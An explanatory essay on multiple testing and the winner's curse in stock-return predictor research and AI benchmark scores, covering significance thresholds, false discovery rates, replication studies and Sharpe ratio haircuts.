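# Discounting AI evaluation gains chosen from many tries: what research on stock return predictability does and does not support

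## How return predictors and AI systems are tested, and why the best result misleads

Since the 1960s, financial economists have searched historical data for variables that forecast which stocks will earn higher returns. These variables are called predictors (or "factors" or "anomalies" in some finance papers), and Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014) catalogued 316 of them in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*. Many have since produced lower returns than the original papers reported. This may be partly because researchers try many variables and publish the ones that did best, and the best of many noisy results is usually due in part to luck.

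AI developers also choose among many attempts. They compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, and a team may train several versions of a model, or run one model under several settings, before it announces a score. It often announces a gain, meaning the difference between the new result and an earlier one. Finance researchers have measured how far later results fall short of published ones. Whether it makes sense to apply a similar discount to AI gains depends on how each field measures results and on how choosing among results affects a measurement.

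### Testing a return predictor

Suppose the predictor is a company's profit relative to its share price. At the end of each month the researcher ranks all stocks by it, buys the ones at the top and sells short the ones at the bottom. (Selling short means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later, which makes money if the price falls.) The two sets of holdings together are a long-short portfolio, and Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, describe it as the typical way to document that a predictor works. A recent example is *Supply Chain Propagation of Textual Signals* (2026), which tests a predictor built from text with the help of a language model. The portfolio there holds the top fifth of firms against the bottom fifth, with equal amounts in each firm, and its return in the following month is

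return = (average return of the top fifth) − (average return of the bottom fifth).

If the top fifth rises by 1.5% and the bottom fifth by 1.0%, the portfolio earns 0.5%. If the whole market drops by 10%, both groups fall, but the difference between their returns may hardly change. The portfolio is built this way to remove most of the effect of market-wide moves and leave whatever the ranking contributes.

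Repeating this for every month in the data gives a long series of returns, and their mean is the estimated effect. Stock returns swing so much, though, that a worthless predictor will often show a positive mean over any given stretch of history. Researchers therefore divide the mean by its standard error, which is roughly the amount by which the mean would vary if history could run again. The result is the t-statistic. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, give the formula as

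t = mean ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √number of months).

If a predictor's returns average 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 4% over 300 months, the standard error is 4 ÷ √300, or about 0.23%, and the t-statistic is 0.5 ÷ 0.23, or about 2.2. A sample of 300 months is realistic. *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2022) cites an average of 291 months across 330 predictors.

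The usual threshold for a t-statistic is 2.0. A predictor whose true mean return is zero would score above 2.0 or below -2.0 only about 5% of the time. Both directions count because an investor can swap the two sides of the portfolio. A t-statistic of 2.2 therefore passes, but narrowly. The same 330 predictors had average t-statistics of about 5.1 when the portfolios gave each stock equal weight and about 3.4 when they weighted stocks by market value. A marginal result is also slow to strengthen, because doubling the t-statistic with the same mean and standard deviation would take four times as many months, which here means a century of data.

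### Scoring an AI system

In the simplest case, a benchmark score is the share of items that an AI system gets right. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, has 500 software engineering tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, took a snapshot of its leaderboard, the public ranking of scores. It listed 173 models, and two were tied for first place at 79.2%.

It may seem odd to attach a standard error to such a number, since the system really did solve that share of those tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supplies the reasoning. Think of the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items of the same kind. Users care about the system's average over the whole pool, and another draw of 500 would have produced a somewhat different score. When each item counts as simply right or wrong, a score of s on n items has

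standard error = √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n).

A score of 75% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 500), or about 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 79%. With 5,000 items, the standard error would be 0.6 points.

The formula can make a benchmark score look more precise than it is. Some benchmarks include several questions about the same passage of text, and a system that misreads the passage tends to get them all wrong. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark of this kind, Miller found a standard error three times what the simple formula gives. The approximation behind the formula is also unreliable for very short benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it with fewer than a few hundred items, and one of its examples is a tool-use test with 20 questions.

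A gain is the difference between two scores, so it contains the noise in both. If two systems each score about 75% on separate sets of 500 items, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points. If they answer the same items and tend to get the same ones wrong, some of the noise cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between their item scores, the standard error falls to 1.9 points. A 4-point gain is then about 2.1 standard errors, which can be read in the same way as the predictor's t-statistic of 2.2. Published results often omit this calculation. Miller says the industry usually prints the highest number in bold, without necessarily testing whether the lead is statistically significant.

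### What choosing does to a result

The arithmetic so far assumes a single try. Suppose instead that a researcher runs independent tests on 20 worthless predictors, each with a 95% chance of failing. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Harvey and Liu use the example of ten predictors, for which the chance is 40%. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that twenty such tests yield one "significant" result on average, though sometimes two or three pass. A reader who sees only a predictor that passed, with a t-statistic of 2.2, cannot tell whether it was one of 20 tried or the only one tested, chosen because a theory suggested it.

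Harvey (2015) presented a more extreme example from AHL Research. It starts with 200 random series with a true mean of zero, picks the ten that happened to do best and combines them in equal parts. The combination has a t-statistic of 4.5. Averaging ten unrelated series smooths out their monthly swings but preserves their high average, which was due to luck, so the portfolio looks far more reliable than a typical series in it.

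Besides letting worthless results pass a test, choosing the best of many results exaggerates the size of real ones. Suppose ten AI systems would each score 75% on the full pool of items, and each is tested on its own random set of 500. Each individual score is unbiased, since it is as likely to be somewhat high as somewhat low. But the top score usually comes from a system that happened to get an easy set of items. On average it is 1.54 standard errors, or about 3 points, above the true level, so the reported score would be about 78% even though all ten systems would score 75% on the full pool.

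This is the winner's curse. Auction theorists studied it early. When bidders have only rough estimates of an object's worth, the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the most. Xu and colleagues apply the term to leaderboards and define the bias as the expected gap between the top-ranked model's observed score and that model's true mean. In finance, Chen and Zimmermann write a reported effect as the sum of the true effect, the author's mistakes and sampling error, so journals that favor large reported effects also unintentionally favor large errors.

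The effect does not depend on the scores following a bell curve. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which examines how developers test private model variants before releasing one, contains a short proof. For the best of N scores to fall below some level, all N must fall below it. If one score does so with probability F, then N independent scores all do so with probability F^N, which is smaller than F unless F is 0 or 1. The best score is therefore more likely than a single score to exceed any level within the scores' range, so its average must be higher unless there is no noise.

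When noise follows the bell curve, the size of the effect is known exactly. The second column below comes from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, and a University of Washington table has the same values for 2, 10 and 27 tries. The third column converts the second into percentage points for systems with a true score of 75% on 500 items.

| Independent tries, all equally good | Expected best, in standard errors above the true level | The same in percentage points |
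|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.0 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.9 |

The inflation grows very slowly with the number of tries. Ten tries inflate the best result by 1.54 standard errors, and the next ninety add less than one more. Going from 100 tries to 200 adds about a quarter of a standard error, and even ten billion tries would give a total of only about 6.4. A common shortcut is the square root of twice the natural logarithm of the number of tries, but *Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out that it overshoots at practical numbers. For 100 tries, it gives 3.03 instead of 2.51. The same paper finds the slow growth little reassurance, because generative AI can make analyses so cheap that the number of tries rises by orders of magnitude. Going from ten tries to ten thousand would raise the inflation in the example from 3 points to about 7.5.

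Two assumptions raise the table's figures. The first is that all the systems are equally good. If one is far better than the others, it will win regardless of luck, and its score needs almost no correction. The second is that the systems' errors are independent. On a real benchmark, every system usually answers the same items, so an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together without affecting which system comes first. Only the part of the error specific to each system contributes to the inflation. If the ten systems' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected inflation is 1.54 × √0.5, or 1.09 standard errors, which reduces the 3 points to about 2.

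Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how much the best score overstates accuracy when configurations share test items and when they don't. They ran one small language model in eight configurations, varying the randomness of its output, the number of worked examples in the prompt and whether it reasoned step by step. They repeatedly drew small tests from a large benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and recorded the best score each time. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 items, the best score exceeded the true accuracy of the best configuration by 3.1 points on average. When each configuration answered its own 8 items, for the same total of 64, the excess was 18.9 points. Much of that sixfold gap comes from having an eighth as many items per configuration, which alone makes the noise about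 2.8 times as large. The rest comes from shared errors and real differences among the configurations.

### The argument for a discount

The argument for treating AI gains the way finance researchers treat return predictors has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Reported AI gains are often the best of many tries.
2. Choosing the best of several noisy results overstates the true value of the one chosen.
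3. Finance researchers have measured how far results chosen in this way shrink afterwards.
4. AI scores resemble return predictors in the respects that matter for this shrinkage.
5. So readers should discount reported AI gains likewise.

The second premise is the arithmetic of the winner's curse. The first is a claim about what developers do, and it is hard to check because many tries go unreported. Finance has the same problem. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, complain that analysts and academics rarely report how many configurations they tried. Harvey and colleagues' catalogue also cannot include variables that failed and were never published.

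The word "likewise" in the third premise could imply a discount anywhere from 10% to 50%. Harvey and Liu describe a common practice of cutting a trading strategy's reported performance by 50%, though they reject this rule of thumb. Chen and Zimmermann attribute only 10% to 15% of published returns to publication bias.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. A benchmark score and a predictor's mean return are both averages of noisy observations, and the formulas for their standard errors are similar. But a percentage discount also depends on how large the true effects are compared with the noise, which can differ between fields even when the number of tries is the same. For example, an inflation of 3 points accounts for all of a reported 3-point gain but only a tenth of a reported 30-point gain.

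## The case for a higher significance threshold in finance

Finance researchers first responded to the number of tries by proposing a stricter test for calling a predictor real, rather than a discount on its reported return. The central proposal in the debate comes from Harvey and colleagues, who catalogued 316 predictors in a paper that circulated in 2014 and appeared in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2016. They argue that a new predictor should have a t-statistic above 3.0, instead of the usual 1.96.

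### Successes on record, failures missing

The catalogue draws on 313 articles, 63 of them working papers. Researchers published about one new predictor a year from 1980 to 1991, about five a year until 2003, and about 18 a year over the next nine years. Nearly all of these predictors had t-statistics above 1.96.

Nearly all the published predictors could pass even if they were worthless, provided that researchers tried enough predictors and left out the failures. If researchers had tested only 316 worthless predictors, about 16 would have passed by luck, so nearly all of them passing would leave little reason to worry. But if they had tested 6,320 worthless predictors and published only the ones that passed, the catalogue would have about 316 entries. Only about one in twenty of those entries would have a t-statistic above 3.0, whereas about half of the published predictors do, so luck can't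 explain the whole literature. How much it does explain depends on how many failures are missing.

Harvey and colleagues expect that their count misses many of the predictors researchers have tried. They searched mainly the top journals, included only a few working papers and usually counted one version of each idea. Most importantly, failed attempts are rarely published. Finance journals also seldom publish replications, so researchers have more reason to look for a new predictor than to check an old one.

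They agree that fresh data would be the cleanest test, but in finance that means waiting years for new returns. Holding back part of the historical record is a poor substitute because researchers can already see all of it. A corrected threshold can be used immediately.

### Two ways to count mistakes

A correction has to limit something, and there are two common choices. The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false discovery in the whole set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries:

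false discovery rate = expected value of (false discoveries ÷ all discoveries),

where the ratio counts as zero if there are no discoveries.

Harvey and colleagues illustrate the difference between the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate with 700 imaginary predictors, 550 worthless and 150 real. If the t-statistics of the real ones average 2.0 and all the tests are independent, about 27 of the worthless predictors and 77 of the real ones pass the usual threshold. The family-wise error rate is practically 100%, but the false discovery rate is only 26%. Nearly half of the real predictors fail, and a higher threshold would exclude more of them.

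Keeping the family-wise error rate low may be reasonable with ten tests, but with a million it would mean dismissing almost every finding to avoid a single false one. Harvey and colleagues could not decide whether finance's hundreds or thousands of tries count as many, so they report thresholds for both the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate.

### Three corrections applied to ten tests

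All three corrections work with p-values. A p-value is the probability that a worthless predictor would produce a t-statistic at least as far from zero as the one observed. A t-statistic of 1.96 has a p-value of 5%. The table lists the paper's ten hypothetical tests from strongest to weakest, with the largest p-value each correction allows at that position.

| Rank | t-statistic | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | BHY limit |
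|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.34 | 0.00% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.17% |
| 2 | 4.56 | 0.00% | 0.50% | 0.56% | 0.34% |
| 3 | 3.43 | 0.05% | 0.50% | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 2.75 | 0.60% | 0.50% | 0.71% | 0.68% |
| 5 | 2.64 | 0.84% | 0.50% | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 6 | 2.63 | 0.85% | 0.50% | 1.00% | 1.02% |
| 7 | 2.49 | 1.28% | 0.50% | 1.25% | 1.19% |
| 8 | 2.21 | 2.71% | 0.50% | 1.67% | 1.37% |
| 9 | 2.17 | 3.00% | 0.50% | 2.50% | 1.54% |
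| 10 | 1.99 | 4.66% | 0.50% | 5.00% | 1.71% |

Tested one at a time, all ten pass, since every p-value is below 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which is ten here, so a predictor passes only if its p-value is 0.5% or less. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% regardless of how the tests are related. Three predictors pass.

Holm's correction controls the same error rate but relaxes the limit after each success. The strongest result must meet a limit of 5% ÷ 10, the next 5% ÷ 9, then 5% ÷ 8 and so on, until a result fails and the procedure stops. Here four predictors pass, and the procedure stops at the fifth, whose p-value of 0.84% is just above the limit of 0.83%. The sixth result would have met its own limit of 1.00%, but it doesn't pass because the procedure has already stopped.

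The Benjamini-Hochberg-Yekutieli correction (BHY) controls the false discovery rate. Its limit at rank b among M tests is

limit = b × 5% ÷ (M × c), where c = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M.

For ten tests, c is 2.93. BHY goes through the results from weakest to strongest until a p-value is at or below its limit, then accepts that result and all stronger ones. Here that is the sixth-strongest result, whose p-value of 0.85% is below its limit of 1.02%, so six predictors pass.

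The divisor c makes BHY valid for any pattern of dependence among the tests. Benjamini and Hochberg's original 1995 version has no divisor and is valid when the tests are independent or positively related. In this example, it would give the tenth result a limit of 5%, and all ten predictors would pass. Only six pass under BHY because the divisor also guards against unusual kinds of dependence.

### From the corrections to 3.0

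For the full catalogue, the Bonferroni limit is 5% ÷ 316, or about 0.016%, which corresponds to a t-statistic of 3.78. Harvey and colleagues calculated the other thresholds from the published t-statistics, first assuming the catalogue was complete and then allowing for hidden tries. For the second calculation, they estimated what distribution of t-statistics across all tries would have produced the published ones, and concluded that 71% of tries were missing, or about 24 for every ten on record.

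| Correction | Error rate it controls | Threshold in 2012, no hidden tries | Threshold with 71% of tries hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | family-wise, 5% | 3.78 | 4.01 |
| Holm | family-wise, 5% | 3.64 | 3.96 |
| BHY | false discovery rate, 1% | 3.39 | 3.68 |
| BHY | false discovery rate, 5% | 2.78 | 3.18 |

Adding all those hidden tries raises the Bonferroni threshold by only 0.23, for the same reason that the expected best of many tries grows slowly. The BHY thresholds barely depend on the number of tries if the mix of good and bad ones stays the same. Without hidden tries, if researchers kept producing predictors at the pace of 2003 to 2012, the 5% BHY threshold would be 2.81 in 2032 and the Bonferroni threshold 4.00.

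The recommended threshold of 3.0 is thus a round number near the bottom of the table, and the authors think it may be too low. They also defend holding new predictors to a higher threshold than old ones. They argue that researchers have already found the easy predictors, that everyone is searching the same limited history of returns, and that computing has made each test much easier to run than in the 1980s, when the effort involved gave researchers a reason to start with their best ideas.

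Of 296 published predictors that had passed the usual test, 158 fail under Bonferroni, 142 under Holm, 132 under BHY at 1% and 80 under BHY at 5%. These counts do not account for hidden tries. Two of the best-known predictors, value (a high book value relative to the share price) and momentum (high recent returns), pass all the corrections, but company size, which is just as well known, passes none. The paper's abstract concludes that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false, but only Bonferroni, which the authors call too stringent, rejects more than half of these predictors.

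A threshold of 3.0 has since become a convention, even for searches that look quite different from the one it was based on. *Beyond Prompting* (2026), which describes an AI agent that searches for predictors on its own, adopts 3.0 to account for "thousands of implicit regressions". A worthless predictor's t-statistic exceeds 3.0 in either direction about 0.27% of the time, so 5,000 independent worthless tries would still yield 13 or 14 apparent discoveries. A Bonferroni correction for that many tries would require about 4.4. Whether 3.0 is enough for such a search depends on how many real predictors the agent finds along with the false ones, which can't be determined from the threshold alone.

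### Related tests and predictors with a theory behind them

All three corrections can be too strict when tests overlap. If two researchers test almost the same predictor, the second test adds little chance of a lucky pass. If every test were identical, there would be only one try, and the usual threshold would be correct. The catalogue contains near-duplicates, including four versions of idiosyncratic volatility, which measures price swings specific to one company, and many ratios that divide something by the share price.

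When Harvey and colleagues count only the 113 predictors they class as market-wide sources of risk, instead of all 316, Holm's threshold falls from 3.64 to 3.29. They also fit a model in which the returns of any two predictors have the same correlation. Raising that assumed correlation from 0 to 0.8 lowers the threshold for a 5% family-wise error rate only from 3.89 to 3.35. Higher correlation makes each try count for less, but matching the published t-statistics then requires more tries (3,110 instead of 1,297) and a larger share of worthless ones (84% instead of 40%).

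The real correlation seems to be low. It averaged 0.15 in a commercial database of more than 400 predictors, and the authors settle on about 0.2. At that level, their model gives a threshold of 3.91 for a 5% family-wise error rate and 2.95 for a 1% false discovery rate, but only 2.27 for a 5% false discovery rate. A reader who would accept one in twenty discoveries being false could take the model as a case for a much smaller increase in the threshold.

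They also want a lower threshold for predictors that come from economic theory. A theory built on a few principles leaves less room to try variants until one works, so a t-statistic of 2.5 for an effect the theory predicted is better evidence than 2.5 for a variable found by searching. They don't say how much lower the threshold should be, only that 2.0 is too low even with a theory. A lower threshold makes sense only if the theory came before the test, which is not always easy to check from a finished paper.

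### Chen's objection: the threshold depends on results nobody sees

It may seem obvious that more tries call for a higher threshold. Chen (2023), in *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?*, disputes this. Suppose researchers try 1,000 worthless predictors and 1,000 real ones, and that 1,000 of the 2,000 exceed 1.96. About 50 of those are worthless, since 5% of the worthless ones pass by luck. The false discovery rate is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%, and the usual threshold is fine despite the 2,000 tries. If all the tries had been worthless, every discovery would have been false. In general,

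false discovery rate at 1.96 = 5% × (share of tries that are worthless) ÷ (share of tries that pass).

Anyone who accepts a 5% false discovery rate needs a higher threshold only if worthless tries outnumber the tries that pass. If there are fewer worthless tries than passing ones, the threshold could be lowered. Each extra try adds evidence, favorable or unfavorable, about how often the field's ideas work.

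Both shares, however, depend on unpublished tries, as Chen demonstrates with Harvey and colleagues' own model. Their baseline estimate has 44% of tries worthless, which gives the threshold of 2.27. Chen changed the 44% to zero and left everything else the same. The threshold fell to 0 because there were no worthless predictors to guard against. Yet the two versions predict nearly the same distribution of results above a t-statistic of 2.57, where the model treats the published record as complete. They differ mainly at t-statistics near zero, where almost no results are published.

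To measure the uncertainty, Chen repeatedly resampled 183 published predictors with t-statistics above 1.96 and re-estimated the threshold each time. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0 to 3.0 for a 5% false discovery rate and from 0 to 3.5 for a 1% rate. Ten other versions of the model mostly gave similarly wide ranges.

BHY always recommends a higher threshold because, as Chen shows, it never estimates the share of worthless tries. For about 300 tests, its formula is equivalent to setting that share at 6.3, though a share can't exceed 1. The 1995 version sets it at 1, as if every try were worthless. Harvey and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They recalculated their threshold without the BHY divisor, allowing for hidden tries, and got 3.05 at a 5% false discovery rate, still above 3.0. But that calculation also sets the share at 1, which is the assumption in dispute.

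Chen also argues that Harvey and colleagues' own estimates contradict their conclusion that most findings are likely false. In their baseline model, 353 of 1,378 tries pass, or about 26%, and 44% of all tries are worthless. Putting those numbers into the formula gives a false discovery rate of about 9%, and a fuller calculation gives 6%, both far below half. *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* attributes the discrepancy to Harvey and colleagues' treating "insignificant" as if it meant "false". A predictor with a t-statistic of 2.7 is unproven under a threshold of 3.0, but many unproven predictors may be real.

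This criticism of the headline claim seems right, but it is a weaker argument for a cutoff of 2.0, because an interval from 0 to 3.0 is compatible with nearly any policy. Researchers can get around the missing data by having a computer generate and test every predictor of a certain kind, so that no failures are hidden. Chen notes that this would give only an upper bound on the share of worthless tries in the literature, since experts should choose better than a mechanical procedure.

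### Do the predictors replicate?

A more direct approach is to rebuild published predictors and count how many still pass. An earlier study by Hou, Xue and Zhang had reported that only 35% did. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, rebuilt 153 predictors and arrived at 82.4%. (Kelly and Pedersen are also affiliated with AQR Capital Management, an investment firm.)

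Most of the gap comes from decisions about measurement. A longer sample, 15 additional predictors and different ways of building the portfolios bring the rate to 55.6%. Leaving out predictors that the original papers had never claimed to be significant brings it to 61.3%. The biggest step, to 82.4%, comes from replacing the raw return with alpha, the part of the return that exposure to the overall market doesn't explain. The paper argues that the theory is about alpha. One predictor, for example, favors stocks that move less than the market. In theory, its raw return should be around zero or below but its alpha should be positive, so it would be a mistake to count it as a failure because of its raw return.

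Correcting for multiple tests matters much less here. The BHY correction lowers the rate from 82.4% to 75.6%, whereas a similar correction in the earlier study cut it from 35% to 18%. Jensen and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with data. The prior expectation for every alpha is zero, which pulls all the estimates down. The model also uses evidence from related predictors. If several similar ratios of company value to share price have earned money, in the United States and elsewhere, each becomes more believable. An additional predictor can therefore improve the others' chances, whereas under Bonferroni it can only reduce them. The two effects happen to cancel, and the rate is again 82.4%. With a prior adjusted for publication bias, it falls slightly, to 81.5%, or 79.8% in a more cautious version.

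However, a high replication rate on American data is limited evidence against luck. The rebuilt predictors cover much of the same history as the originals, so a lucky run in the original study tends to reappear in the replication. Results from other countries and later years are more informative. The model's global estimate, which covers 93 countries, is also 82.4%, although returns are lower after publication than before.

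López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026) extend the objection about shared history in *The False Discovery Rate in Finance*, proving that when published results come from search and selection, nobody can determine the false discovery rate from in-sample statistics alone, meaning statistics from the data researchers searched. They direct this at the recent studies that found most predictors genuine. It seems to apply equally to Harvey and colleagues' estimate that 71% of tries are missing, which also rests on published t-statistics.

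Even if most published predictors replicate, an additional one may give investors little new information. *A New Look at Anomalies and the Replication Crisis* (Chib, Xiao and Zhao, 2025) reexamined the same 153 predictors to see which ones a given set of factors could already account for, and classified 132 as redundant in this sense.

### A threshold without a count of tries

In *What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?*, Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao (2026) give the latest defense of the higher threshold. They say that researchers often misunderstand or misapply existing corrections for multiple testing. They argue that a valid correction has to account for dependence among the tests, use the right distribution for the t-statistics of worthless predictors and reduce the bias from seeing only selected results. Their method produces a lower bound on the threshold without any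 assumption about the total number of tests, and they conclude that researchers should require a t-statistic of at least 3.0.

This removes the guess about how many tries are hidden, one of the weakest parts of the 2016 argument. It may not answer Chen's objection, which is about the share of tries that are worthless, not their number. The two positions barely overlap, since Chen's interval for a 5% false discovery rate ends at 3.0, where the new lower bound begins.

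Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao also recommend reporting the local false discovery rate, which is the probability that a predictor is worthless given its t-statistic. The ordinary false discovery rate is an average over all predictors that pass, so the much stronger ones can make a predictor that barely passes look more reliable than it is. The local rate compares it only with predictors that have about the same t-statistic. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (2025) justifies this interpretation by proving that, as the number of independent tests grows, the share of false discoveries in a narrow window just above a given value approaches the local rate at that value.

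By Bayes' rule, the local rate at a t-statistic of t is

local rate = w × f₀(t) ÷ [w × f₀(t) + (1 − w) × f₁(t)],

where w is the share of tries that are worthless, f₀(t) is how often worthless predictors land near t, and f₁(t) is how often real ones do. The table below applies the formula to the 2016 paper's baseline model, in which w is 44% and the true strengths of real predictors, measured in standard errors, follow an exponential distribution with a mean of about 2. The last column keeps the real predictors the same but makes 90% of tries worthless.

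| t-statistic | p-value | Local rate if 44% of tries are worthless | Local rate if 90% are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.6% | 30% | 83% |
| 3.0 | 0.3% | 5% | 39% |
| 4.0 | 0.006% | 0.3% | 3% |

Under the baseline model, a predictor with a p-value of 4.6% has a 30% chance of being worthless, even though only about 9% of all predictors with t-statistics above 1.96 are worthless. The p-value itself is easy to misread as the chance that the predictor is worthless. At a t-statistic of 3.0 that chance is about 5%, which may be the most intuitive argument for the higher threshold. But the estimate depends heavily on the unknown share of worthless tries, and the last column shows that the chance at 3.0 could instead be 39%. At 4.0 it is small either way, so Chen considers local rates for strong published predictors much easier to estimate than a threshold for the whole field.

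### What a t-statistic above the threshold leaves out

None of these methods measures how large a surviving effect is. A t-statistic combines the size of an effect with the amount of data behind it. A portfolio with annual volatility of 15%, the figure Harvey and colleagues use in their model, needs an average return of about 10% a year to reach a t-statistic of 3.0 over 20 years, but only 6.4% over 50 years. Two predictors can therefore both reach 3.0 even though one earns over 50% more than the other. In the same model, about 70% of the predictors that count as real have average annual returns below half their volatility, or less than 7.5% when volatility is 15%.

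A higher threshold keeps out far more worthless predictors, but it also worsens the winner's curse for weak but real ones, so their reported returns are further from the truth if taken at face value. Suppose a predictor's true effect is 2.0 standard errors, so its t-statistic would average 2.0 over many repetitions. It passes a threshold of 1.96 slightly more than half the time, and when it does, its t-statistic averages about 2.8, an exaggeration of nearly 40%. It passes a threshold of 3.0 only 16% of the time, with an average of about 3.5, an exaggeration of more than 75%.

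## From a threshold to a discount on the size of an effect

Investors also need to know how much to take off the reported return of a predictor that passes the threshold. Finance researchers have approached this in three ways. Two of them, the Sharpe ratio haircut and the deflated Sharpe ratio, use the number of tries. The third, empirical Bayes shrinkage, uses the spread of the results and gives a modest discount for most published predictors.

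### The Sharpe ratio haircut

Investors often compare strategies by their Sharpe ratios. A strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A long-short portfolio funds its purchases with its short sales, so no risk-free return is subtracted. The predictor from the first section earned 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 4%, so its monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.125. Multiplying by √12 gives an annual ratio of 0.43. Sharpe ratios from here on are annual unless stated otherwise.

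The ratio is closely related to the t-statistic:

t = Sharpe ratio × √years of data.

Over 25 years, a ratio of 0.43 gives the same t-statistic of 2.2 as before. Harvey and Liu use this relationship to turn a correction for multiple tests into a lower Sharpe ratio:

1. Convert the Sharpe ratio to a t-statistic and find its p-value.
2. Correct the p-value for the number of tests. With the Bonferroni correction, this means multiplying it by that number.
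3. Find the t-statistic that would have the corrected p-value if there had been only one test.
4. Convert that t-statistic back to a Sharpe ratio.

The haircut is the percentage reduction in the Sharpe ratio. The t-statistic falls by the same percentage, because the number of years of data doesn't change.

| Original t-statistic | Tests | p-value | Corrected p-value | New t-statistic | Haircut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
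| 3.0 | 10 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 2.21 | 26% |
| 3.0 | 50 | 0.27% | 13.5% | 1.49 | 50% |
| 6.0 | 50 | 0.0000002% | 0.00001% | 5.33 | 11% |

The correction for 50 tests multiplies the p-value by 50 whether the t-statistic is 3.0 or 6.0. This lowers a t-statistic of 6.0 by only 0.67 but one of 3.0 by 1.5, because each further rise in the t-statistic shrinks the p-value by a larger factor. A flat percentage cut can't be right for both, which is why Harvey and Liu reject the industry's habit of cutting every Sharpe ratio by half.

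They illustrate this with strategies from the literature. After adjusting for 50 tests, a strategy that buys stocks with high earnings relative to their price loses almost 50% of its Sharpe ratio of 0.43. "Betting against beta", which favors stocks that move less than the market, has a ratio of 0.78 and loses only 7.9%. The difference comes partly from the amount of data, since the second strategy's t-statistic of 7.29 implies a record of almost 90 years, compared with about 50 for the first.

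Harvey and Liu's full method simulates the other tries from the 2016 model of predictor returns, which allows the tests to be correlated, and applies Holm and BHY as well as Bonferroni. The haircut is almost always above 50% for Sharpe ratios below 0.4 and at most 25% for ratios above 1.0. These cutoffs would shift with the length of the record. In an example from their software, BHY cuts a ratio of about 0.9, measured over ten years, by 52% after 100 tests.

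The same method can set a minimum return. With 20 years of data and 10% volatility, a strategy has to earn 4.4% a year to pass a single test at the 5% level, but 7.4% under BHY if it is one of 300.

The user has to supply the number of tests, and Harvey and Liu acknowledge that this takes judgment. The number matters a lot for borderline results, since going from 10 tests to 50 nearly doubles the haircut on a t-statistic of 3.0.

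Treating the haircut as a forecast is also a mistake, because the reduced Sharpe ratio is the one that would be equally convincing from a single test, not the one the strategy will probably earn. For example, a t-statistic of 2.0 after 50 tests has a Bonferroni-corrected p-value of 100%, so the haircut removes the entire Sharpe ratio. The strategy's expected return could still be well above zero if many of the 50 strategies were real, but the Bonferroni correction ignores how many were.

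### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, compare the best strategy from a search with the best that luck alone would be expected to produce. Their luck threshold is the expected highest Sharpe ratio among N independent, worthless strategies:

luck threshold = √V × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))].

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the tries, γ is a constant of about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The part in square brackets approximates the expected best of N tries, measured in standard errors, as in the first section's table. For 100 tries it is 2.53, close to the exact value of 2.51.

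With five years of data, the Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √5, or 0.45, so the luck threshold reaches 1.0 after about 45 tries. At 45 tries the best ratio averages 1.0, but the chance that it exceeds 1.0 is only about 44%. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they warn that anyone who goes beyond 45 tries is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a ratio of 1.0, a warning reproduced in Donoho's lecture notes, *STATS 207 L18* (2020).

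The next step is to ask how convincingly the observed ratio exceeds the luck threshold:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − luck threshold) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²)].

SR is the observed Sharpe ratio, T is the number of returns and Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Both ratios have to match the frequency of the returns, such as daily ratios for daily returns. The denominator adjusts for returns that don't follow a bell curve. Negative skewness means large losses are more common than large gains, and a kurtosis above 3 means extreme returns of either kind are more common than on a bell curve.

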